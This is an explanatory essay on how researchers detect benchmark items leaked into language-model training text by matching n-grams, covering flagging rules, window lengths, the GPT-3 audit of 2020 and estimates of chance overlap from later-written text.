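# Why benchmark items share phrases with training text without having leaked

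## How matching word sequences are used to look for leaked test items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Each item has a question and a correct answer, and some also include a passage to read. GSM8K, for example, contains math word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A model's score is the share of items it answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers take them as a sign of how well it will do on similar new questions.

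That reading is unsafe if the training text already contained the items. The problem used to be easy to avoid. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the designer of an evaluation generally fixed both the training set and the test set. Now a developer chooses the training text, somebody else writes the test, and most of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, holds about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Infini-gram mini*. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open language models, describes a training text of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than anyone could read.

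Test items get into training text by several routes. Benchmark authors post their files on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and web crawlers copy them. Blogs and papers quote items as examples, and online quizzes reuse them. Developers also train on text generated by other models, and some of that text is based on benchmark problems. As Zhang and colleagues note, anyone who tests a commercial model also sends the questions to its provider, which may store them and later train on them.

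A leaked item can inflate a score because the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this effect in versions of Llama 2 (2023) that other researchers had deliberately trained on test sets. They compared accuracy on each item's original wording with accuracy on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same gap in the untouched model. The leaked wording gave an advantage of 18.7 percentage points on average, or 6.2 points after a single pass through the test set. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions showed no advantage (−1.2 points). *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a later model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples and 53.3% after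 training on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six benchmarks.

These are large doses, given late in training. An item that occurs once among trillions of tokens may have much less effect. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal states, cites earlier work showing that a model can memorise an item without this changing its answer.

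### N-grams and the two rules for flagging an item

Evaluators who have the training text usually look for leaked items by searching it for matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. An item of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, because one starts at every word except the last n − 1. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-word sentence, "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". It has 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 three-word n-grams, beginning with "this is a" and "is a fake".

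A program cuts every benchmark item into n-grams, often after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation, and stores them in a lookup table. It then goes through the training text once and marks each stored n-gram that appears there. OpenAI's audit of GPT-3 in 2020 made this kind of search common. The program outputs a list of matching n-grams for each item, and auditors need a rule for deciding from that list whether to count the item as leaked.

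The any-match rule flags an item if even one of its n-grams occurs in the training text. The coverage rule flags an item only if a set share of its n-grams occurs there, where

coverage = matching n-grams ÷ (L − n + 1).

An item is called dirty if a rule flags it and clean otherwise. Suppose three of the ten n-grams in the 12-word sentence occur in the training text: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". The any-match rule flags the sentence, but a coverage rule with a threshold of 80% leaves it clean because the sentence's coverage is only 30%. Some evaluators measure coverage in words instead of n-grams, which gives 7 in 12, since the first two matches share two words.

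The two rules differ most on long items. A 200-word reading passage has 200 − 13 + 1 = 188 13-grams. Suppose a character in the passage says, "you can lead a horse to water but you cannot make it drink." The saying is 13 words long and appears on many web pages. If nothing else in the passage occurs in the training text, exactly one 13-gram matches. The any-match rule flags the passage, although its coverage is 1 in 188, or about 0.5%. The table compares this with three other cases for the same passage.

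| What the training text contains | Matching 13-grams | Any-match rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13-word saying only | 1 of 188 | flags it | 0.5% |
| 100 consecutive words of the passage | 88 of 188 | flags it | 47% |
| The whole passage | 188 of 188 | flags it | 100% |
| The whole passage with every 13th word changed | 0 of 188 | does not flag it | 0% |

Both rules have been in use for years. For earlier model releases, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists any-match rules for GPT-3, GLaM, FLAN and PaLM 2, a requirement of more than 70% coverage for PaLM, and thresholds of 20% and 80% for Llama 2. More recently, *Tmax* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if any 13-token window also occurs in a benchmark task. Xu and colleagues take a 50-character string starting at each word of an item,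 and call the item clean below 20% coverage, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%.

The better rule depends on what the evaluator does with the result. A developer cleaning training text loses little by removing too much. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing every row that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, which eliminated 0.13% of 630 million rows. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also removed generated textbooks based on 13-gram overlap, and the search flagged only about 0.07% of tokens.

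False positives, meaning flagged items that did not leak, do more harm when the evaluator wants to know how much leakage has raised a score. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and that a model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others. If a search flagged exactly the leaked items, the model would score 30 points higher on flagged items than on the rest. Now suppose that an any-match rule also flags 400 items that did not leak, because they contain sayings and stock phrases. The model then averages 66% on flagged items, and the gap falls to 6 points. It would wrongly appear that half the benchmark had leaked and that leakage hardly mattered.

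### Choosing the length of the window

Short n-grams catch stock phrases. The extreme case is in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a program that screens prompts for attacks. Its developers compared candidate training rows with their held-out tests using runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the rows. They then switched to runs of three words. Even 13-word sequences can be stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues found a 14-word stock opening from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, in the Pile, a training collection from 2020: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". It contains two 13-grams and could begin many different questions.

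Long n-grams miss edited copies. In the last row of the table, someone has changed 15 of the 200 words, leaving no unchanged run of 13 words. With 8-grams, the same edited copy would have 75 matches out of 193, or 39%, but the horse-to-water saying would give six matches instead of one.

Singh and colleagues tested window lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens on models from 2023 and concluded that windows longer than 8 tokens missed cases on nearly every benchmark. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had at least one match at 8 tokens and 33.8% at 10. However, they count a match as real if the model does better on the matched items, whether or not those items were in the training text. They also doubt whether some of the extra matches on tests like PIQA are true positives, since the model picks the more probable of two answers and any familiar phrase in an answer may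 raise its probability. On mathematics problems, they found many meaningless matches, such as "a mosaic with chips of".

Eight-token windows are also in current use. The K2 Team raised the window for questions from its search program's default of 5 tokens to 8, so that a match needs a longer overlap. Evaluators can also change the text before splitting it into windows. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training collection, keeps windows of 13 but first removes very common English words, and it filters out boilerplate and exam instructions. Other programs give common phrases less weight because a match on one is unlikely to lead to a real leak, as *Olmo 3* (2025) notes for extremely common n-grams.

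Matching word sequences does not find a reworded test item, whatever the value of n. *K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which covers training text machine-translated into 36 languages, gives this as a reason to search the English originals before translating them. A clean result therefore means only that the search found no close copy.

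### What a match may show

When an n-gram does match, there are four things it may show. The examples below are all invented.

- The item and the training text share a phrase. Invented example: a reading item about two brothers who run a bakery contains the horse-to-water saying, and so does a web page about managing staff.
- They share a source passage, that is, existing text from which somebody built the item. Invented example: an item reprints an encyclopedia paragraph about a lighthouse and asks why the last keeper left. Dozens of websites carry the paragraph, and none of them has the question.
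- The training text contains the question alone. Invented example: somebody posts on a forum, "A farmer has 17 crates and sells 5 a day. After how many days are fewer than 4 left?" Nobody replies.
- The training text contains the question with its answer. Invented example: a revision site prints the farmer question and adds "Answer: 3 days".

Leakage here means that the benchmark item is in the training text, either as a question alone or as a question with its answer. The farmer question has leaked in both examples, while the bakery and lighthouse items overlap with the training text without having leaked. The any-match rule can flag all four cases. Coverage helps with the bakery item, but much less with the lighthouse item, where the copied paragraph may make up most of the text. Somebody has to look at what surrounds each match to tell the cases apart.

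Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge the matches. In a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025, 58% of dirty items appeared with the question and answer worded as in the benchmark. Another 6.2% had the answer in different words, 30.2% had the question without the answer, and 3% were false positives. One false positive was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue. The question is shorter than the 50-character strings used in the search, so a single chance match was enough to mark it as dirty.

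The 3% false positive rate comes from items that had all passed a coverage threshold of 80%, which removes most shared phrases beforehand, so the same rate shouldn't be expected from an any-match rule. The judge also had no separate category for a shared source passage, although for reading tests the search looked for the passage and not the question. Zhang and colleagues give more varied examples of matches between the Pile and 15 test sets. These include leaked questions in MATH and MMLU, but also news reports, song lyrics, legal wording and the full name of a camera lens. They chose the examples as illustrations, so the list gives no rates.

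Many papers use the word "contamination" for all of this, but they disagree on what it covers. For Singh and colleagues, an item is contaminated when its overlap score passes a threshold, whatever the reason, so all four kinds of match can count. *Excess Separability* includes the source document without the question, and even later discussion of the benchmark. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, use a much stricter definition, in which the training text must give some signal of the correct answer. They generally exclude test questions without answers, although they accept that training on them probably raises scores and note that other authors do count them. Zhang and colleagues prefer "train-test overlap", partly because they do not think overlap is always bad. The farmer question on the forum is therefore leakage in the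 sense used here, and it is contamination under Singh and colleagues' definition but not under Palavalli and colleagues'.

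## The GPT-3 audit of 2020

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model together with an audit of its training text. Most of that text came from Common Crawl pages from 2016 to 2019. The rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, which training covered about 3.4 times. Developers still borrow from the audit. *MixtureVitae*, for example, cites it for the 13-word window.

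An audit of the previous model, GPT-2, had found that only a small part of the test data, often a few percent, overlapped with the training text. GPT-3 and its training set were roughly a hundred times larger, so Brown and colleagues expected a lot of overlap. Their first search for it, before training, was meant to delete matching text. Their second, after training, labeled test items dirty or clean. Appendix C of the paper gives the different rules for each search.

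### Deleting matching text before training

The first search compared the training text with the development and test sets of every benchmark in the study. A program put everything in lowercase, ignored punctuation and looked for shared 13-grams. It then edited the training text in four steps:

1. It ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents.
2. It cut out every other matching 13-gram, along with a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces.
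3. It threw away pieces shorter than 200 characters.
4. It deleted the whole document if the cuts had split it into more than 10 pieces.

An earlier version of the program deleted a whole document after a single match. Brown and colleagues dropped this rule because it produced too many false positives in long documents such as books. In their example, a test set is based on Wikipedia, and one article quotes a line from a book. The earlier version would have deleted the whole book because of that line, although the book contains no test question. The revised rule deletes only the line and some text around it. A long book with ten such lines scattered through it could still be deleted entirely.

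The first step was the 10-document rule, in which Brown and colleagues took a high document frequency (the number of documents that contain an n-gram) as a sign of innocent overlap. They found that most 13-grams matching more than 10 documents contained "common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate, or similar content", which they wanted the model to learn. The saying about leading a horse to water would be a typical case.

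Leaving 13-grams that occur in many documents in the training text is reasonable for sayings and contract clauses, but the rule can also keep leaked questions and remove harmless phrases. If 15 quiz sites have copied a test question, its 13-grams occur in at least 15 documents, so the program leaves the question in the training text. It cuts out a saying that occurs on only six pages. The developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which helps when sites copy whole pages from each other, but not when each site prints the question among different text. They also say that most of the frequent 13-grams were harmless, but not what share.

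Because of a bug, the deletion program failed on long documents such as books, and much of the matching text stayed in. Brown and colleagues discovered this only through the second search, after they had trained the model. Training had taken about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and they judged it too expensive to repeat. Several benchmarks were almost entirely in the training text, including four language-modelling tests made from Wikipedia and a test based on children's books, so they left these out of the paper. For the others, they tried to estimate how much the remaining overlap had affected the scores.

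### Flagging dirty items after training

The second search used a different window for each benchmark. Brown and colleagues took the 5th percentile of item length, which is the length that only about 5% of the items fall below. They used this number of words as n, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13 for ordinary tasks:

n = min(13, max(8, 5th-percentile length in words)).

The minimum n was meant to avoid chance matches, and the maximum kept the search fast enough. The reading tests have long items, so their n was 13. For Winograd, a test of pronouns, n was 9, and for PIQA it was 8, so a PIQA item could count as dirty for sharing a much shorter phrase with the training text than a reading item could.

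The second search applied the any-match rule, with no exception for common phrases. Brown and colleagues describe the 10-document rule only as part of the first search. A proverb found on thousands of pages was therefore enough to make an item dirty in the second search, though the first would have ignored it.

The GPT-3 team also searched all the text they had collected, although the model was trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents. Some dirty items may therefore match only pages that GPT-3 was never trained on. The team deliberately accepted these false positives so they could be confident that the clean items really were clean.

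The table gives the results for the tests discussed below. QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The translation tests are scored by BLEU, which compares the model's translation with a reference translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | n | Dirty items | Score on all items | Score on dirty items | Score on clean items |
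|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 13 | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD2 | 13 | 11,136 of 11,873 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 13 | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| German to English | 12 | 739 of 2,999 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| English to German | 12 | 739 of 2,999 | 30.9 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| Reversed words | 2 | 660 of 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Anagrams, outer two letters at each end fixed | 2 | 705 of 10,000 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
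| Symbol insertion | 7 | 8,565 of 10,000 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| PIQA | 8 | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Winograd | 9 | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |

### Passages without their questions

QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP each give the model a passage and ask questions about it. More than 90% of the items in each were dirty: 7,315 of 7,353 in QuAC (99.5%), 11,136 of 11,873 in SQuAD2 (93.8%) and 8,898 of 9,536 in DROP (93.3%). A reader who saw only these figures would think that GPT-3 had seen nearly all of the three tests.

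Brown and colleagues then read some of the matches. They found the passages in the training text, but none of the questions and answers. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, which was part of the training text. Under the any-match rule, a copied passage makes every question about it dirty. The invented lighthouse item is the same kind of case. The three tests together have more than 27,000 dirty items.

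How far to trust this finding depends on how many matches were checked. The main text of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" says that the finding held for every overlap inspected, but it does not give a number. If the inspectors read 30 matches chosen at random and found no leaked question, as many as 10% of all matches could still be leaks (at 95% confidence). After 300 matches the limit would be about 1%, which for SQuAD2 would still mean about 110 items. An item can also match several documents, and someone who opens only the Wikipedia article will not notice that the same passage also occurs in a copy of the test file.

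For DROP, Brown and colleagues make the stronger claim in the appendix that every matching training document contained only the passage. They do not explain how they checked so many documents, but if they did check them all, this deals with both problems. They make no such claim about QuAC or SQuAD2.

### News snippets and palindromes

About 25% of the items in the German–English translation test, from a 2016 competition, were dirty. Each item is a sentence with its translation, so a leaked item would appear in the training text as a pair. None of the flagged items did. The matches were in one language only and were mostly snippets about events in the news.

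On the German test, GPT-3 did worse on the clean items than on the whole set, by 2.2 BLEU points into English and 1.0 into German. The Romanian test had 423 dirty items of 1,999 and the French test had 411 of 3,003, but in all four directions GPT-3 did as well or slightly better on the clean items than on the whole set. It is conceivable that a model translates into English better when it has already read the English sentence, but these two tests do not show this. The simplest explanation here is that the dirty German items were easier to translate, though that reading would need a further test in any other case.

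The word puzzles show how an any-match rule can select easy items. Brown and colleagues created tasks in which the model has to recover a word from a distorted version, as in "alaok = koala". The searches ignored punctuation, and most used 2-grams because the items are short. The item "kayak = kayak" therefore becomes "kayak kayak", which matches any page where the word occurs twice in a row. Most of the matches were palindromes or other trivial cases, and few were solved puzzles.

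These are also the items that need no unscrambling. In the anagram task in the table, GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the dirty items and 37.4% of the clean ones because the search had removed the easiest words from the clean set, not because the model had memorised the answers. For reversed words, the clean score was 26% lower than the overall score, the largest relative drop in the audit. But GPT-3 could hardly do this task, solving about 10 of the 660 dirty items and 28 of the 9,340 clean ones.

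In the symbol insertion task, the model has to remove stray symbols from a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The search ignored those symbols, so it found many meaningless matches. It flagged 86% of the items, with no effect on the score.

For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues used a narrower search. They looked for whole three-digit problems in two written forms, one with a plus or minus sign and one in words. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions in the training text. Searching for the whole problem produces few false positives, but it is practical only when there are few ways to write the problem.

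### PIQA and Winograd

Reading the matches was inconclusive for PIQA, where 29% of the items were dirty. OpenAI had assembled its training text before the PIQA test set came out, so the text cannot have included the published test, and the test answers were hidden. But the training text did include some of the web pages that crowdworkers had used to write the items. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the dirty items correctly and 79.3% of the clean ones.

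Brown and colleagues suspected that the PIQA items that workers had copied were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean items. They could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

Later work seems to weaken the argument from the smaller model. Singh and colleagues list PIQA among the tests on which smaller Llama models from 2023 gained more from overlap than larger ones. They suggest the larger models already scored so high that they had little left to gain. If so, a small model could show the same drop as a large one even when memorisation is the cause.

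*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) provides some evidence that leaked items explain only part of the gap between GPT-3's overall and clean scores on PIQA. It repeated the audit for FLAN, a later model with a training text almost five times as large. Only 93 of 1,838 PIQA items had matches for both the goal and the solution. If the same 93 items had overlapped with GPT-3's training text, and GPT-3 had got all of them right as a result, it would have gained about 19 correct answers over the roughly 74 expected at the clean rate of 79.3%. That is 1 percentage point, while the actual gap was 3 points. Copies of both parts could therefore explain about a third of the gap, although a page with only the solution might help too.

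Winograd is the clearest case of leakage in the audit. Each item, called a schema, has an ambiguous pronoun, and the model has to work out whom or what the pronoun refers to. An invented example is "The baker thanked the plumber because she had fixed the oven." Brown and colleagues read the matches and found that 132 schemas really were in the training text, although in a different format from the one used to test the model. They marked the Winograd results with an asterisk as well.

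The paper gives two figures for the share of Winograd items that were dirty, 45% in the main text and 60% (164 of 273) in the table. Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table's figure seems more likely to be right, because 45% of 273 is 123, fewer than the 132 schemas they found in the training data. If the search flagged all 132, then about 80% of the dirty items had leaked. In DROP, a much larger share of the items was dirty, but none had leaked.

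### Inferring leakage from clean and dirty scores

Brown and colleagues also used the scores as evidence. If GPT-3 had memorised answers, it should do worse on the clean items than on the whole test. They treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the overall score as a warning sign. Most tests showed almost no difference, so the researchers concluded that either the search had greatly overestimated leakage or leakage had little effect. It is not possible to determine from the scores which explanation is correct.

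Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If d is the share of dirty items, then

overall score − clean score = d × (dirty score − clean score).

When few items are dirty, the overall score stays close to the clean score almost regardless of how the model does on the dirty items. In HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending, 152 of 10,042 items were dirty. GPT-3 scored 7 points higher on those than on the clean items, but its overall score was only 0.1 points above its clean score. This small difference suggests that the published score was barely inflated, but it is very little evidence about whether leaked items help the model.

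Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest, and that this could hide an effect of memorisation. They think this unlikely because many of the differences were close to zero and small models showed much the same differences. But in 16 of the 42 rows of their table, at most 8% of the items were dirty, so a difference close to zero was to be expected there anyway.

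When d is close to 1, there are too few clean items for a reliable comparison. GPT-3 scored 54.1 on QuAC's 38 clean items against 44.3 overall, a difference that would be remarkable in a larger sample. Singh and colleagues judge such a difference by dividing it by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole test and N is the number of clean items. If the result is below about 2, the difference could easily be due to chance.

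The next table shows this calculation for five of the tests. For PIQA and Winograd, σ can be calculated from the percentage of correct answers. Brown and colleagues do not publish σ for the F1 scores, so the table uses an assumed value of 40 points.

| Test | Clean items | Overall minus clean score | Standard error | Ratio | What the training text contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 638 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | Passages only |
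| PIQA | 1,312 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | Some web pages that the item writers used |
| SQuAD2 | 737 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Passages only, in the matches read |
| Winograd | 109 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 132 of the schemas |
| QuAC | 38 | −9.8 | 6.5 | −1.5 | Passages only, in the matches read |

Someone judging by the scores would suspect the wrong test. DROP has by far the largest ratio, although its questions had not leaked. About half of Winograd had leaked, but its difference is well within the range of chance. Even with the largest possible σ for DROP's average score, its ratio would still be 3.7. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but questions about the same passage are usually dirty or clean together. The 638 clean items therefore come from far fewer passages, and the true standard error is larger.

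Brown and colleagues think the clean DROP items come from a slightly different distribution. This is plausible, since a passage with no match anywhere on the web is probably unusual in other ways too. But the scores aren't enough to confirm it. That would require comparing the clean and dirty questions, for example by checking how many of each require arithmetic.

Brown and colleagues also make a slip in the appendix. They write that if the clean score is much better than the overall score, the search may have marked easier items as dirty. They should have written "harder", because removing easy items from the clean set lowers the clean score, as happened with the anagrams.

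### Later tests of the method

The search can also miss leaked items, which then stay in the clean set and raise its score, making leakage look harmless. Singh and colleagues think this happened in earlier audits, including GPT-3's, because the windows were too long. They estimate that overlap raised the PIQA score of the largest Llama model by 10 points or more, compared with 3 in the GPT-3 audit. Their method is also correlational, though, so it shares the older comparison's weakness. They warn that choosing a search by how large a score difference it produces can favour one that merely picks out easy items.

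An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know what they put into the training text. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained one model on the original text, one on that text plus passages from an earlier edition of SQuAD, and one on that text plus the passages with their questions and answers. The average F1 scores over three runs were 9.07, 9.78 and 11.45, so the passages alone gave about 30% of the gain from the full items. This suggests that a copied passage has some effect, although models that score around 10 out of 100 are a poor guide to what a large model would do.

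The researchers then divided the SQuAD items by how much of each overlapped with the training text, and tested the model that had seen all the answers. It scored 10.21 on the dirty items and 11.37 on the rest. Leakage had raised its overall score by more than 2 points, but the usual comparison between the groups would suggest that it had not helped. The groups seem to reflect overlap with the training text before the answers were planted, since every item would have been dirty afterward. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when a search misses leaked items.

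More recent audits have had the same difficulty with tests whose items are almost all dirty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) leaves out results for benchmarks with too few clean or too few dirty items. For some tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so much of the text matched that Meta's researchers could not estimate the effect of the overlap. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to select training text, found heavy overlap with SQuAD, yet its model did slightly better on the items with less overlap. Singh and colleagues recommend reading the matches by hand when a search flags nearly everything, as OpenAI did with the reading tests in 2020.

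Developers have also changed the search to reduce the number of such cases. *MixtureVitae* deletes from its list of test 13-grams any that also occur in the benchmark's own training questions, which removes wording that the whole benchmark shares. *K2-Horizon* splits each item into its question, its answer and any passage, scores each document by how much of the item it contains, and removes only documents that score at least 0.85. A page that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies the whole item, and so should a Wikipedia page that contains only the passage.

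## How much new writing overlaps with an older corpus

OpenAI's audit of GPT-3 flagged tens of thousands of benchmark items for matching the training text, but OpenAI had no figure for how many would have matched if none had leaked. Researchers can estimate that number from text written after the training data was collected. Such text cannot have leaked into the training data, so any overlap between the two has another cause.

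### Documents written after the Pile

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared new writing with the Pile, a training collection from 2020. They were studying how much language models copy and needed to know how much people repeat each other as a baseline. They took the first 1,000 tokens of each of 500 documents from a later collection, all written after the Pile's cutoff date. The documents were Reddit posts and scientific papers, two kinds of text that also occur in the Pile.

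Merrill and colleagues' program indexes all 334 billion tokens of the Pile. At each token of a new document, it finds the longest string ending there that also occurs in the index. They illustrate this with letters instead of tokens. If the corpus consists of "hello" and "world" and the new document is "lloyd", the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, because "l", "ll" and "llo" occur in "hello", "y" occurs nowhere, and "d" occurs in "world". These lengths give the share of new n-grams for any n.

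About 5% of the 2-grams in the later documents were absent from the older corpus, compared with about 98% of the 10-grams. The longest string shared with the older corpus at each token averaged 4.74 tokens, and the longest in all 500 documents was 66 tokens.

The Pile's own validation set, which its compilers had set aside for testing models, overlapped much more with the training set than the later documents did. Of 500 validation documents, 25.0% shared a 50-gram with the training set and 13.6% shared a 100-gram. For 2.4%, the entire 1,000-token sample occurred in the training set. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the validation set is contaminated, and they use the later documents as their baseline instead.

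Duplicates probably don't explain the whole difference, because the Pile also contains computer code. Merrill and colleagues mention a 64-token string from the Apache software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. A program file with that licence at the top would share a long n-gram with the Pile even if somebody wrote the file after the Pile was compiled. Reddit posts and scientific papers contain little text of this kind, so 2% is too low a baseline for a coding benchmark.

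### What a 2% match rate means for the any-match rule

Suppose 2% of the 10-grams in new writing match. A benchmark item of 100 tokens has 91 10-grams, and if each matched independently of the others, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − 0.98⁹¹ = 84%.

A rule that flags an item if any 10-token window matches would then flag about five in six items that had not leaked. Rounding affects this figure, since a true rate of 1.5% would give 75% and 2.5% would give 90%.

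The real figure must be lower because matches come in clusters. Neighbouring 10-grams share nine tokens, so a shared string of 12 tokens produces three matches, and the 66-token string produced 57. The same number of matches therefore falls on fewer items. The table keeps the match rate at 2% and varies only the length of the shared strings, which are assumed to be scattered at random.

| Length of each shared string | Matching 10-grams per string | Chance that a 100-token item has a match |
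|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 | 84% |
| 12 tokens | 3 | 46% |
| 19 tokens | 10 | 18% |
| 66 tokens | 57 | 5% |

Shared strings also cluster in certain documents, such as papers that reprint a standard questionnaire, so a typical item is even less likely to contain one.

A comparison with a larger corpus suggests that matches cluster strongly in some texts. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022, about eight times as much as the Pile. They looked for strings from 1,000 short stories, 1,000 explanations and 4,388 film reviews that people had posted in May 2024 or later. Almost every text shared a 30-character string with the web. But in all three groups, the median share of a text covered by matches of at least 50 characters was zero. Fifty characters are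 roughly nine words, and the stories and explanations were around 500 words long, so at least half of these texts contained hundreds of strings of that length without a single match.

The film reviews also show that recently dated text is not always new. On average, more than 7% of a review's text fell within 50-character matches, although the median was zero. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other sites. They attribute the high average to plagiarism. If every review counts equally, however, these 135 can account for only about 3 of the 7 percentage points, so reviews with less overlap must account for the rest. Anyone who uses later text as a baseline should remove such copies first, because they make innocent overlap look more common than it is.

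### Differences between subjects

Reddit posts and scientific papers are a narrow sample. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) cover more subjects in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They took documents from the Pile's test set, which is also held-out text, and kept up to the first 200 words of each. They measured each sample's coverage, here the share of its 7-word strings that appeared anywhere in the Pile's training set. For two subjects, they also measured documents from after the Pile's cutoff.

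| Subject | Held-out documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| Scientific preprints | 39.3% | 22.7% (August 2020), 20.5% (June 2023) |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 41.0% | not measured |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 62.3% | not measured |
| DM Mathematics (generated exercises) | 72.8% | not measured |
| GitHub (computer code) | 76.9% | not measured |

A 200-word sample has 194 7-grams. On average, about 63 of them (32.5%) also appear in the older corpus if the sample is from a Wikipedia article, and about 121 if it is from a court opinion. Duan and colleagues also give 39.3% for Wikipedia in one place, but that is their figure for preprints, so 32.5% is more likely to be correct.

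The order of the subjects reflects how much their authors are expected to reuse wording. Judges quote statutes and earlier rulings exactly, because changing a word could change the law, and they state their decisions in set phrases. Programmers copy licence notices and must declare functions in a fixed syntax. A computer program wrote the mathematics exercises from templates, so thousands of questions differ only in their numbers. Biomedical papers report methods and statistics in standard ways. *Project Alexandria* (2025) compared scientific texts with language models' restatements of them, and most of the shared 11-word strings its researchers read were filler phrases common in scientific writing. Wikipedia has stock sentences, and other websites copy its paragraphs.

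The openings of documents may also add to the overlap, since a court opinion starts with the names of the court and the parties, and a program file often starts with its licence. Merrill and colleagues found that the share of new n-grams hardly changed over the first 1,000 tokens of the Pile's validation documents, which suggests that this effect is small overall, though it could still be large for law or code.

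Held-out documents overlap with the training set much more than later documents on the same subject do. The Pile's preprints date from before July 2020. Held-out preprints had an average overlap of 39.3%, compared with 22.7% for papers from August 2020, and the average fell only another 2.2 points over almost three more years. If changing language and topics were the main cause, the decline should have been more gradual. Held-out papers may overlap more because the training set contains closely related papers, such as another by the same group. Duan and colleagues also collected the later papers by a slightly different route, though they do not expect that to matter.

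The two studies' match rates are hard to reconcile. In the preprints from 2023, 20.5% of 7-word strings matched, compared with 2% of 10-token strings in Merrill and colleagues' sample. Seven words are about nine tokens, and one extra token should not make so much difference. Differences in the kinds of text and in how each program splits it into words may explain part of the gap. Until somebody runs both programs on the same documents, these figures are safer for comparing subjects than as exact rates for any benchmark.

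This kind of overlap also interferes with methods that do not search the training text. Duan and colleagues studied membership inference, or judging from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.512 on biomedical papers. When the researchers limited the papers from outside the training text to those with at most 20% overlap, it scored 0.792. They warn against building tests this way, because the two groups of papers then differ in more than whether they were in the training text.

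### How often a string should occur by chance

The subject of a text gives only a rough idea of whether a particular match is surprising. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) estimated how surprising matches of individual strings were. Psycholinguists compare a model's word predictions with the time people take to read each word of a passage, and this comparison would be unreliable if the passages had leaked into the model's training data. Oh and colleagues therefore looked for the longest string that each passage shared with the Pile and asked whether it could be there by chance.

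Let p be the probability that a string starts at any given place in ordinary text, and N the number of words in the corpus. The chance that the string occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the expected number of occurrences is N × p. Oh and colleagues estimated p with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. They marked a string as unlikely to be a coincidence if its chance of occurring was below 5%. For the Pile, their cutoff corresponds to p of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹³, which implies that N is about 1.8 × 10¹¹ words.

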